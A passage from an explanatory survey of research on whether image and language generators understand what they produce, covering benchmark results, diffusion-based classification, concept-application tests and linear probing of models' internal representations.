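Here g is performance at generating, u is performance on tests of understanding, and ε is a gap large enough to matter. In other words, a model understands less than a person who produces equally good work. West and colleagues measured understanding with a selective test, in which the model chooses the right answer from several candidates, and an interrogative test, in which it answers questions about something a model has generated.

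On 10 of 13 text datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. GPT-4's accuracy at choosing also depended heavily on how subtle the wrong options were. When it had to pick the right summary of an article, it scored 100% if the wrong options summarized unrelated articles, but 19% if they were summaries with small factual changes.

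In the interrogative test, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, and then answered that one of them had sketched the house once. Some other errors are debatable. GPT-4 said the story suggested that the plumbing came after the walls, which fits the order in the text, but West and colleagues marked this wrong because builders usually install plumbing first. The pattern also reversed on prompts with exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, where GPT-4 was often better at checking its sentences than at writing them. The paradox therefore depends on the task, and both models are now old.

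The image half has a more basic problem. Midjourney generated the pictures, but other models were tested on them, so the test results are not evidence about Midjourney. Given a caption and two pictures, people chose the right picture in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the set of prompts, and the best CLIP-type model did so in 85% to 88%. When the wrong picture was a near miss for the same prompt, the best models' accuracy fell to between 69% and 76%. Other models, including BLIP-2 and Google's Bard, answered questions about Midjourney's pictures less accurately than people did. West and colleagues also did not measure how well people draw, but assumed that an average person would do worse than Midjourney.

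### Using the generator as its own judge

A diffusion model can take the test itself, without drawing anything. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned the training task from the first section into a way of choosing between captions:

1. Add noise to the picture's latent, as in training.
2. Have the network predict the noise once for each candidate caption, from the same noisy latent.
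3. Record the squared error for each caption.
4. Repeat with many draws of noise and choose the caption with the lowest average error.

A correct caption gives the network information about the picture under the noise, which should make the noise easier to predict. The average prediction error also approximates how improbable the picture is under a caption, so if every caption is equally likely beforehand, the one with the lowest error is the most probable.

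Suppose the picture has a red square above a blue circle. The errors in this table are invented, and each is an average over all the numbers in the latent.

| Noise level t (of 1,000) | "red square above blue circle" | "blue circle above red square" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.212 | 0.215 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 0.148 | 0.156 | 0.008 |
| 700 | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.005 |
| 900 | 0.061 | 0.059 | −0.002 |
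| Average | 0.12875 | 0.13225 | 0.0035 |

The correct caption has the lower average error, even though its error is higher in the noisiest row. Errors vary far more between rows than between captions, so both captions need to be tested with the same noise. Testing the correct caption only on the first two rows and the wrong one only on the last two would give averages of 0.180 and 0.079, making the wrong caption look much better.

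Li and colleagues tried the method on Winoground, a set of picture pairs whose captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". A model scores only if it picks the right caption for both pictures, so guessing gives 25%. People score 89.5%, while Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 38.5% and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 33.0%. The two models use the same text encoder, so Stable Diffusion's advantage must come from how it links the text to the picture. Stable Diffusion scored only 29.2% on pairs where the swapped words were relations or descriptions. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, found a clearer difference between diffusion models and CLIP in matching attributes to objects. CLIP could recognise the attributes but did no better than chance at matching them to objects.

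Jeong and colleagues tested models on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks and found only partial support for the suggestion in those early results that generators are more accurate at judging images than models trained for recognition. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did best on position, ahead of every version of CLIP, but CLIP was usually better at recognising objects and counting. Averaged over the tasks, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 39% and earlier versions of Stable Diffusion scored 43%, although it draws such scenes much better than they do.

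Jeong and colleagues then gave each version its own correct pictures to classify. Versions that generated more accurately also classified more accurately, with a correlation of 0.77. This is close to the test needed to check the paradox, and the result goes against it. But the test included only pictures that the model had drawn correctly, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had just six of those for position. Accuracy also fell sharply when a version classified another version's pictures, by up to 40 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which suggests a narrow ability to recognise relations such as "left of" in pictures of a familiar style.

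Part of the problem is that the scoring gives every noise level equal weight, though some levels contain no useful signal for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. When Jeong and colleagues learned better weights from 5% of each dataset, the model's accuracy at matching attributes to objects on one benchmark rose from 63% to 98%. They didn't change the network's parameters, so its noise predictions must already have contained the information. This supports Harding's information condition but not the use condition, because the experimenters supplied the noise-level weights.

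Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, looked for shortcuts in the same kind of score. They gave a model an image of a strawberry and a banana and had it choose between captions such as "a red strawberry and another object" and "a yellow strawberry and another object". When the fruit had natural colours, Stable Diffusion 2 picked the right colour in 21% of cases and the other fruit's colour in 64%. OpenCLIP did worse, with 11% and 87%. When the fruit had unnatural colours, both models were right about 62% of the time. Fathi and colleagues think that "strawberry" already accounts for the red, so the colour word ends up attached to the banana. OpenCLIP did better on materials and textures, where it was right in 26% of two-object scenes and Stable Diffusion in 8%.

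Object size also affects the score, which adds up errors over the whole picture, so a large object counts for more than a small one. If the wrong caption changes only a small object, errors from the large one can hide the difference. The classifier may then choose the wrong caption even if the generator represents the small object correctly. This problem affected Stable Diffusion more than OpenCLIP. Both approaches still struggle to tell left from right. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that none of the models it tested could do so in its hardest setting.

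### Systems that draw and answer questions

Researchers can have a multimodal model draw a scene and then judge the result. Lyu and colleagues do this with BAGEL to get better pictures. BAGEL draws a picture and then answers whether it matches the prompt. If the answer is no, BAGEL writes an instruction for correcting the picture and carries it out, for up to four rounds. In one example, the prompt specifies a cup behind a woman. BAGEL first draws the cup in front of her, then identifies the mistake when it checks the picture.

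With this loop, BAGEL's overall score on TIIF rose from 68.3 to 69.7 for short prompts and from 66.5 to 71.1 for long ones. For long prompts at least, BAGEL seems to detect some errors that it cannot avoid while drawing, which is the opposite of the paradox. This evidence is indirect, because the scores do not measure how often BAGEL's criticisms were correct, and extra attempts may account for some of the gain. BAGEL also uses different components for writing text and making images, so any gap between how well it draws and how well it judges may reflect a difference between those components, much as with Midjourney and CLIP.

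Labelled diagrams suggest a similar gap in commercial systems. *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes good pictures from GPT-5 with absurd labels. GPT-5 did much better at labelling a picture the blogger uploaded, although he tried only one. *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026), on the same blog, still reported bad labels in August 2026. If the uploaded picture was typical, the errors come more from placing words on a new image than from naming the parts.

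### Correct definitions and failed applications

A language model writes and judges with the same network, which removes the problem of separate models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) uses this fact. It argues that a few good exam answers are enough to show that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways and exam questions are designed to catch them. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it can pass the same exam without understanding the concept. The paper calls this a potemkin, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

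"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models had to define each concept, then recognise examples of it, produce one under given constraints, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit. They defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate", a measure of failure to apply the concept, was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word did not rhyme.

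For recognising examples, a rate of 1 means guessing, not being wrong every time, so 0.55 means that the models were right in roughly 72% of cases. It is unclear how much the models differ from people, since plenty of students can recite a definition they cannot apply. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. The results show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use the concept, but they do not rule out that the model represents the concept internally. Queloz and Beckmann's view that models contain many mechanisms of uneven quality would predict the same mixture of good definitions and bad applications.

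### What a correct picture leaves open

Memorisation is the most obvious alternative explanation for a good picture. A generator trained on thousands of images of spoons in cups can produce another without a general rule for "in". The best way to control for this is to withhold some combinations during training, but outside researchers cannot do this with a commercial model, and they rarely know what was in its training data. They can only request pairs that are unlikely to occur together, such as a monkey and an iguana.

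Even a model's success on new combinations does not show how it produces them. Two of Wang and colleagues' small generators draw spatial relations about equally well but use different circuits. Legible lettering in a FLUX picture does not by itself show that the model represents letters.

A third difficulty is that an AI model often judges whether a picture is correct. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) show how this judgment can go wrong with figures of speech. One of their prompts is "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up." A faithful picture shows an island of that shape, but a generator may add an actual dragon. A common type of automated check tests whether each thing in the prompt is visible, so adding the dragon raises the score.

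Ma and colleagues wrote questions that distinguish between the subject and the comparison, and used them to test five generators on 193 prompts in four languages. 34% of the pictures got full marks for keeping the comparison from appearing as an object, while 58% got the lowest or second-lowest mark. Overall scores ranged from 77.4 for DALL·E 2, from 2022, to 79.3 for Grok Imagine. The other generators included GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Such a small improvement in four years is hard to believe, because the scores also cover whether the scene is coherent. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, judged the pictures and may have missed differences that a person would notice.

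### Marcus's bicycles

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that drawing well is not a sign of understanding. In *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding the world* (September 2022), he separates three questions: whether the pictures are good, whether they match the words, and whether the system understands the world they depict. He thought the pictures were clearly good. In matching the words, the systems did well with an astronaut riding a horse but poorly with a horse riding an astronaut. To test understanding, he used prompts about parts and their functions, such as "Sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground". Stable Diffusion failed nearly all of them. Marcus asked how a system that does not understand what wheels are could be a major advance towards artificial intelligence.

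Newer models no longer fail on many of Marcus's examples. In November 2024, his co-author Ernest Davis tried 17 prompts of this type on ChatGPT, allowing three attempts at each with feedback between them, and ChatGPT failed on 11. Davis (2025) repeated those 11 with GPT-4o for *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, and it failed on four. It now labelled the parts of a bicycle that roll on the ground. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April that included a horse riding an astronaut.

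Marcus has moved to harder cases. In *Image generation*, he found errors in a bicycle that Google's Imagen 4 had labelled. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"* (April 2026), he examined another labelled bicycle, in which a brake is labelled "seat stay" and the large rear gear is labelled "rear brake". A modern disc brake would sit about there, but this bicycle has an older type of brake. Marcus concludes that the system combines pieces of different diagrams without understanding how the parts work. Because the system could imitate hundreds of labelled bicycles online, he also asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers. The result had a derailleur inside the back wheel.

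The best reply starts from something Marcus concedes, which is that the average person could not draw this tandem either. Most people know what a derailleur or a brake is for, or at least that a bicycle needs brakes, without being able to draw one in the right place. A bad drawing is therefore poor evidence that someone lacks this knowledge, and the same should apply to a model. There are also several ways for a picture to go wrong that have little to do with understanding:

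- Chance plays a part, through the starting noise. West and colleagues counted a Midjourney prompt as a success if any of its four images matched, which gives a higher score than judging one image at random.
- One component may fail while the others work, as when Wang and colleagues' generator lost its signal for word order.
- The prompt may have no clear answer. Marcus himself points out that nobody can say what a picture of an impossible object should look like.

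Repeated failure under varied conditions is harder to explain away. Davis asked GPT-4o for a bicycle with no wheels and an unbroken chain, and it got the chain wrong each time, even after he described the problem. Chance probably doesn't explain this, but a faulty component could, as another of his tests illustrates. He asked for a coffee cup with many holes and objected that the coffee would run out. After the next attempt had the same fault, ChatGPT replied that such a cup could not hold liquid without spilling and suggested a solid inner lining. It then drew nearly the same leaking cup again. The explanation is only modest evidence of understanding, because Davis had already told ChatGPT what was wrong. But he had not suggested the lining, and the picture showed no sign of that idea.

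## Probing image generators for depth, meaning and letters

When an image generator draws a brake in the wrong place, the network may lack information about where brakes go, or it may have that information but not use it in the image. Probes test for such information directly by predicting a property, such as depth, from the network's activations while its weights stay fixed.

### How a linear probe works

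The experimenter runs many inputs through the network and records the activations x at one layer. Each activation gets a label y, such as the distance from the camera to whatever is at that point in the picture. A linear probe predicts the label as

ŷ = Wx + b

W contains one weight for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing W and b to minimize the squared differences between ŷ and y over the training cases. The experimenter then tests the probe on cases not used for fitting.

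In this invented example, each activation has only two numbers, and the labels are distances in metres.

| Activation (x₁, x₂) | Distance y | Prediction ŷ | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | 5.5 | fitting |
| (1, −1) | 8 | 7.5 | fitting |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | fitting |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 2.5 | fitting |
| (0, 2) | 3 | 2 | testing |
| (2, 0) | 8 | 9 | testing |

The best fit is ŷ = 2.5x₁ − x₂ + 4, which misses each test case by 1 metre. Always guessing 4, the average of the training labels, would give errors of 1 and 4 metres. The activations therefore seem to carry some information about distance, though a real experiment would need far more than two test cases.

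The weights also define a direction in activation space, (2.5, −1). Adding a positive multiple of this vector to an activation raises the predicted distance, while moving at right angles to it, along (1, 2.5), leaves the prediction unchanged. If a linear probe can predict a property from the activations, researchers say the network encodes that property linearly.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a more flexible one might compute the answer itself. A depth-estimation network can turn pixel values into distances, but that doesn't mean the pixels themselves represent depth. A linear probe can do much less of this computation. The layers of the network being probed also multiply activations by matrices, so they could easily extract the same information as a linear probe.

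### Checking what the probe learned by itself

Even a linear probe can succeed for the wrong reasons. With 1,280 numbers per activation and only 500 training cases, the probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, including meaningless ones. Testing it on new cases exposes this failure, and three further controls address others.

One check is to fit the same probe to an untrained network, which has the same design but random weights. Its activations still carry information about the input, so the probe may do fairly well. Only the trained network's improvement over this score is evidence of something it learned.

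Another control is to shuffle the labels. If the four training distances in the table become 2, 5, 8 and 1, the best fit changes to ŷ = −0.5x₁ + x₂ + 4, which misses the test cases by 3 and 5 metres. A probe that still did well after shuffling would point to a flaw in the experiment. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studied networks that process strings of symbols, probes for whether a count was odd or even scored at least 99.97%, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, about the same as guessing.

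Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a problem that arises when the same words occur in training and testing. A probe for parts of speech could memorise that "circle" is a noun without using anything the network had worked out about the sentence. Their control task gives each word a random label and keeps it the same in every sentence, so that a probe can learn the task only by memorising words. They then calculate

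selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Yet other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that a control task with random labels cannot draw on the network's representations. An activation that identifies the word contains most of what a probe needs to look up that word's random label.

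### Depth in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues began this line of work with a study of Stable Diffusion version 1.4. They generated 1,000 pictures from different prompts, using 15 denoising steps for each. They then removed offensive or distorted pictures and those without depth, such as black-and-white comic art. This left 617 pictures, 246 for training and 371 for testing.

A generated scene has no true distances to measure, so the labels came from two other networks. TRACER outlined the most eye-catching object, and MiDaS estimated the relative depth of each pixel. The probes therefore learned to predict the two networks' outputs for the finished picture, including their errors.

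Chen and colleagues fitted separate probes for each of the 15 steps and each of the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers, in which image positions exchange information. At a layer with a grid of 16 by 16 positions, each position has 1,280 numbers. The depth probe applies the same 1,280 weights at every position to produce a coarse depth map, then enlarges it to the size of the picture. Because the weights are shared, the probe cannot simply learn that objects tend to be in the middle.

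The Dice coefficient measured how well the probe's object outlines matched TRACER's. It is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the probe and TRACER each mark 100 positions, and both mark 85 of the same positions, the coefficient is 0.85. The measure for depth was root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Source of the activations | Object overlap, step 5 | Object overlap, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
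|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Network that converts between latents and pixels | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights, best result | not given | 0.30 | not given | 0.95 |

The random network did much worse, so most of what the probes found depends on training. The converting network processes the same latents but contains little depth information that a linear probe can read, even when the picture is finished. The denoising network must therefore have computed depth or something closely related to it, rather than just passing on a pattern already plain in the latent. Convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring positions, gave weaker results than self-attention. This makes sense because judging depth usually requires comparing distant parts of a scene.

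The probes also succeeded surprisingly early. At step 2, a probe could already outline the object, although the decoded picture still looked like noise. By step 5, another probe could recover the layout of a hotel room, which MiDaS could not do until it was given the decoded picture from step 11. The comparison is slightly unfair to TRACER and MiDaS, which were not built for noisy pictures, whereas each probe was trained on data from its own step. The result still matters, because the probe at step 2 correctly predicts where the object will be in the finished picture. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the main objects and their arrangement become stable in some layers early in denoising. Its evidence is coloured maps of activations, with no labels to check them against.

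### Moving an object by changing activations

To test whether the U-Net uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted each object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide. They then adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the shifted outline, and let denoising continue with the same prompt and starting noise. In the two-number example, adding (1, −0.4) to the activation (0, 2) raises the predicted distance from 2 to 4.9 metres, and the real experiment does this for a whole grid at once.

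The researchers edited the first five steps for object outlines and the first three for depth, since later edits to the outlines could no longer move the object. Five shifts for each of the 371 test pictures gave 1,855 new pictures. The median overlap between the requested outline and the object was 0.69 in the new pictures, versus 0.46 in the originals. The median depth error relative to the requested map fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

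A comparison with random edits of the same size would have strengthened this evidence, because random edits might raise the overlap by accident, for example by making objects larger. But the requested shifts varied in direction, and a general disturbance is unlikely to move objects to the right place each time. The results are good evidence that these activations help determine where objects appear. They are weaker evidence about depth specifically, because shifting a depth map also moves the objects in it.

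Chen and colleagues also inserted a second object into the depth map and moved it further away. The new object then appeared further back in the picture, sometimes blurred or smaller. They had already shrunk the object in the map, so its smaller size is not independent evidence of perspective. They show only a few examples and did not score them.

### Viewing direction in newer generators

None of the controls for Chen and colleagues' depth probes rules out that the probes rely on simpler cues in the picture. For instance, the bottom of a photograph usually shows nearby ground, so a probe could predict a point's depth fairly well from its height in the picture. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, designed an experiment to separate a property of the scene from such cues.

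Ding probed image generators for the direction from which the camera views two objects. He rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor, and adjusted the camera so that the centres of the spheres stayed at the same two pixels in every view. Only perspective, shading, shadows and the appearance of the floor changed. He added noise to these pictures and passed them through frozen generators, including two diffusion transformers, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction, the probes predict the cosine and sine of the angle instead of the angle.

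For comparison, Ding trained a small neural network on measurements of the picture alone, such as the sizes of the spheres and their shadows. He then tested everything on new camera paths, some going well outside the positions used for training. The table gives the average error in degrees, which would be 90 for guessing.

| What the predictor receives | New views near the training cameras | New views far from them |
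|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α activations | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium activations | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 activations | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| PixArt-α's input, before the first layer | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Measured sizes and shadows | 2.4 | 63.4 |

Near the training cameras, a few measurements of sizes and shadows in the picture predict viewing direction as well as activations do, so a successful probe there is no evidence that the network encodes anything more. Most of the probes still work far from those cameras, where the measurements fail, so the generators seem to encode viewing direction in a more general form than these measurements. Shuffling the labels removed the effect in PixArt-α, the only model in which Ding tried it.

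The result is less general for other objects. For cylinders, the PixArt-α probe's error was 3.0° near the training cameras and 67.8° far from them. For scanned household objects, the errors were 22.7° and 94.4°, the second no better than guessing. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the three models, did much better on the scanned objects, with errors of 6.8° and 14.4°. Every view far from the training cameras also had an unfamiliar camera height for its direction, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of distance from that of height.

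The interventions in PixArt-α had mixed results. At the seventh of the model's 28 blocks, removing the two directions that encode the viewing angle raised the error of a probe at the next block from 6.7° to 36.6°. Removing six other directions, which accounted for at least as much variation, raised it only to 8.8°. Later layers therefore take much of their information about the viewing angle from those two directions.

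However, editing the angle did not rotate the view as intended. When Ding set the activations to a view rotated by 90° or 180°, the materials and shadows changed, but the view moved by at most 7°. In another experiment, he adjusted the latent during denoising to push the probe's prediction towards a new direction. The prediction could come within 10° of the target, but the picture kept its old perspective and the spheres only changed colour.

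This does not contradict Chen and colleagues' results. They edited activations across the whole grid, whereas the probe for viewing direction read only the positions of the two spheres, which take up 5% of the latent. Most of what determines perspective is in the floor and background. A property can therefore be readable at one place in the network without that place controlling it. The evidence on steering is also limited, since the edits to the activations were tested on only eight pictures that the model could already reproduce accurately.

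It is also unclear how far these findings extend to the largest generators. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026), another probing study, used smaller models and warns of a gap between them and models such as FLUX and Qwen-Image.

### Where Stable Diffusion encodes the meaning of a noun

In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) asked where Stable Diffusion encodes what people know about the things it depicts. They used an existing dataset in which people had rated 1,000 nouns on 229 attributes, from 1 to 5. A bear, for example, would score high on "is it dangerous?" and low on "is it lightweight?". They generated 50 pictures for each noun, using the noun alone as the prompt.

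They fitted probes to the layers of the CLIP text encoder and to the U-Net at each of 50 denoising steps. In the U-Net, they probed both the output and the bottleneck, the middle stage where the grid is smallest. The probes used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. Fitting then minimises

Σ(y − ŷ)² + α‖W‖²

In the two-number example, a penalty of α = 1 shrinks the weights from (2.5, −1) to (2, −0.8). The typical training error rises from 0.5 to 0.73 metres, but the error on the two test cases falls from 1 to 0.42 metres. This protection against fitting chance patterns in the training data matters much more when each activation has thousands of numbers. Braunstein and colleagues also tested the probes only on nouns that had not appeared in training, so memorising words could not help.

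The prediction error was lowest at the output of CLIP. It was higher at the bottleneck and highest at the U-Net's output, where it rose in the early steps and then levelled off. Attributes related to life and movement, such as "can it run?", were easier to predict than average. Physical attributes, such as "does it have corners?", were harder to predict than non-physical ones, such as "do you love it?", even though the model's task is to draw objects. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP supplies the human-like meaning and that diffusion acts as a visual decoder that turns this meaning into a picture.

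The one-word prompts make that conclusion hard to establish. The rating belongs to the noun and not to any particular picture, so all 50 bears have the same rating for danger, whatever they are doing. The noun can reach the U-Net only through CLIP, and the starting noise has nothing to do with it. In the notation used earlier for information,

I(rating; U-Net state) ≤ I(rating; CLIP output)

The U-Net cannot contain more information about the rating than CLIP's output does. It could only make that information easier for a linear probe to extract. The other details that denoising adds, such as the bear's position and pose, make the probe's task harder.

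The probes also had different settings, which weakens the comparison. For CLIP, the search for good settings covered penalties from 110 to 180 and activations compressed to between 80 and 160 numbers. For the U-Net's output, it covered penalties from 8,000 to 14,000 and activations compressed to between 1,550 and 1,950 numbers. These ranges suit the size of each representation, but some of the difference in error may come from the probes.

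Braunstein and colleagues also report that 99.74% of the probes on the final latent were statistically significant. To test this, they shuffled the human ratings 2,500 times and counted how often the probe's predictions fitted the shuffled ratings better than the real ones:

p = (number of better-fitting shuffles + 1) / (2,500 + 1)

A p-value below 0.05 means that the match between predictions and ratings is unlikely to be chance, but the predictions may still be poor. With 200 test nouns, a correlation of 0.2 would normally pass, though it accounts for only 4% of the variation. The test also leaves the fitted probe unchanged, so it does not measure what a probe could learn from shuffled labels. Some failures are uninformative too. The question "Does it have feathers?" failed on at least part of the data because nearly all the nouns have the same rating.

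A further analysis fits the conclusion less well. Braunstein and colleagues checked whether pairs of attributes that go together in people's ratings also have similar probe weights. The ratings and weights agreed for 64.8% of pairs in CLIP, 70.9% at the bottleneck and 75.8% at the U-Net's output, so the U-Net's output is the most human-like by this measure. They emphasise that CLIP separates attributes that go together in people's ratings, which may be useful but differs from matching human judgement.

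The results support the narrower claim that much of what people associate with a noun can be read before denoising begins. They don't show that denoising adds nothing to meaning. Chen and colleagues' prompts usually did not specify the depth of every part of the scene, so much of that information must arise during denoising. Stable Diffusion also outperformed an OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder on Winoground, and experiments that alter the text embedding suggest that the image network does some of the language processing.

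### When words become harder to read

In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, the text representation changes from layer to layer along with the image. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) used small neural networks as probes to predict whether each text token belonged to a noun, an adjective, a number, a spatial relation such as "above", or none of these. Accuracy fell with depth in all three models tested, most of all for spatial words. In one set of measurements, it dropped from over 99% at the start to between 88% and 95% at layer 36, depending on the noise level.

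The paper calls this "prompt forgetting", but according to its appendix, the fall does not prove that information is lost. The network might have spread it out in a form harder to decode. Larger probes hardly improved the scores, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The information may also have moved into the image positions, which these probes did not read. Training rewards only a good prediction for the image, so the text tokens do not have to keep information about a word once the image positions have used it.

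It is also unclear what the probes were detecting. Each word had one category, so a probe could succeed by recognising the word "above" without detecting any more general information about spatial relations. Control tasks address this problem. The fall in accuracy may therefore mean only that individual words become harder to identify.

Adding text activations from an early layer back into later layers improved the pictures. On a standard test of object positions, Stable Diffusion 3.5's score rose from 25.75% to 32.00% and FLUX.1's from 19.50% to 25.25%. The later layers can therefore benefit from a clearer version of the prompt. But the improvement doesn't show whether the original information had disappeared or was just too weak, because strengthening the text could help in either case.

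### Letters in FLUX

Image generators were long bad at lettering, but FLUX.1 is much better at it. Chang, Feucht and colleagues (*Does FLUX Know What It's Writing?*, 2025) asked whether FLUX.1 has a general representation of a letter or has only memorised common letter shapes. They used FLUX.1-Fill, a version that fills in missing parts of a picture. They printed words on a grid, covered one letter and gave the model an empty text prompt, so that it had to infer the letter from the rest of the grid.

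Some grids repeated one word on every line, with one line in capitals or a different font. Others contained pairs, each showing the same word in two styles. To complete a capitalised line, the model might have to draw "A" where the other lines have "a", so copying the shape would not be enough. Half of the tests used random strings instead of words.

| Task | Right letter, words | Right letter, random strings | Right style, words | Right style, random strings |
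|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, repeated word | 39.6% | 23.9% | 56.9% | 51.7% |
| Capitals, word pairs | 16.4% | 2.0% | 67.6% | 64.4% |
| Font, repeated word | 12.1% | 17.2% | 19.8% | 26.4% |
| Font, word pairs | 6.5% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 30.0% |

Random guessing would get the letter right about 2% of the time, the case 50% and the font 25%. In the tasks with capitals, a letter counted as right only if its case was also right. FLUX.1-Fill chose letters well above chance in most of the tests, and usually did better with words than with random strings. It was much less successful at matching the font. The scores are approximate, because about 30% of the filled patches were unrecognisable and a text-recognition program judged the letters.

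Chang and colleagues then fitted linear probes for letter, font and case to activations from the first denoising step. They compared the results with those from the latent of the same grid before the transformer had processed it. They tested the letter probes on fonts that had not appeared in training. A probe should do well on these fonts only if it reads a more general code for "R" than the letter's shape in a few fonts.

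Probes for font and case already worked well on the latent. Letter probes carried over to new fonts only in the transformer's middle layers. This suggests that the transformer turns shapes into something closer to the identity of a letter, and that later layers no longer keep it in the same readable form. Grouping similar activations without labels revealed no clear letter groups in a middle layer. This is compatible with the probe results, because letter identity may account for only a small part of the differences between activations.

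The probes read letters that were already visible in the grid, not the covered one. They show that the network recognises printed letters in some form, but not that it uses the same information to write. No intervention tested whether it does. One could change the middle-layer activations of the printed letters from "R" to "K" and see whether the model then fills the gap with a "K".

### Which of Harding's conditions a probe can meet

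By itself, a probe can meet only the information condition, and what information it finds depends on which cases the experimenter leaves out of training. Testing on new pictures from camera positions used in training would not have distinguished viewing direction from shadow size, nor would testing on new examples of letters in fonts used in training have distinguished letters from shapes. A high score is therefore most informative when the property and its likely substitutes no longer vary together in the test cases.

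To meet the use condition, an intervention must change the picture itself in the expected way. Changing the probe's prediction is not enough, as the recoloured spheres show. Chen and colleagues' edits come closest to meeting the condition, though Harding would also want checks that other properties stayed the same.

Testing the error condition requires something that the internal state could be wrong about. A generated scene has no depth apart from what the generator draws, so an early state that predicts the finished picture is more like a plan than an observation. If the probe and the picture disagree, the plan may have changed or the probe may have failed. Printed letters allow a clearer test because the grid contains a right answer. Suppose the model mistakes a printed "Q" for an "O" and fills the gap with "O". If a probe also decodes "O" from the activations, and changing the activations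 to encode "Q" corrects the drawing, that would be good reason to say that the model had misrepresented the letter.

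## What language models encode about things they never see

Colours, cities and board positions are useful for testing a model's representations because an experimenter can look up the right answer. A language model trained only on text never receives any of them as input, so if its activations reproduce the arrangement of colours or the map of the world, that structure must have come from the text.

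### Colour words and colours

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) used 330 colour samples that 51 English speakers had named. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. The researchers ran each of the 18 most common colour words through three early language models in 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the activations.

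Two measures show how closely a model's activations for colour words match the way people see colours. The first is a rank correlation between how similar the activations for two colour words are and how similar the colours look, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The second uses a linear map to predict a colour's CIELAB coordinates from the activations. Its score, called selectivity, is how much better the map predicts than the same map fitted to shuffled colours.

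| Source of the word vectors | Rank correlation | Linear map, gain over shuffled colours |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText, which learns one fixed vector per word | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Counts of which words occur within three words of the colour word | 0.17 | 0.71 |

Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode the structure of colour markedly better than counts of neighbouring words do, but the table suggests a smaller difference. These counts alone give most of the result, probably because writers use "violet" and "purple" for many of the same flowers and dresses.

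In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models a few examples of "left" in a small grid made of text characters, then tested whether the models could use "right" correctly. Smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could often correctly use words that the examples did not include.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta. They ran 39,585 place names through the model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. Their measure was

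R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

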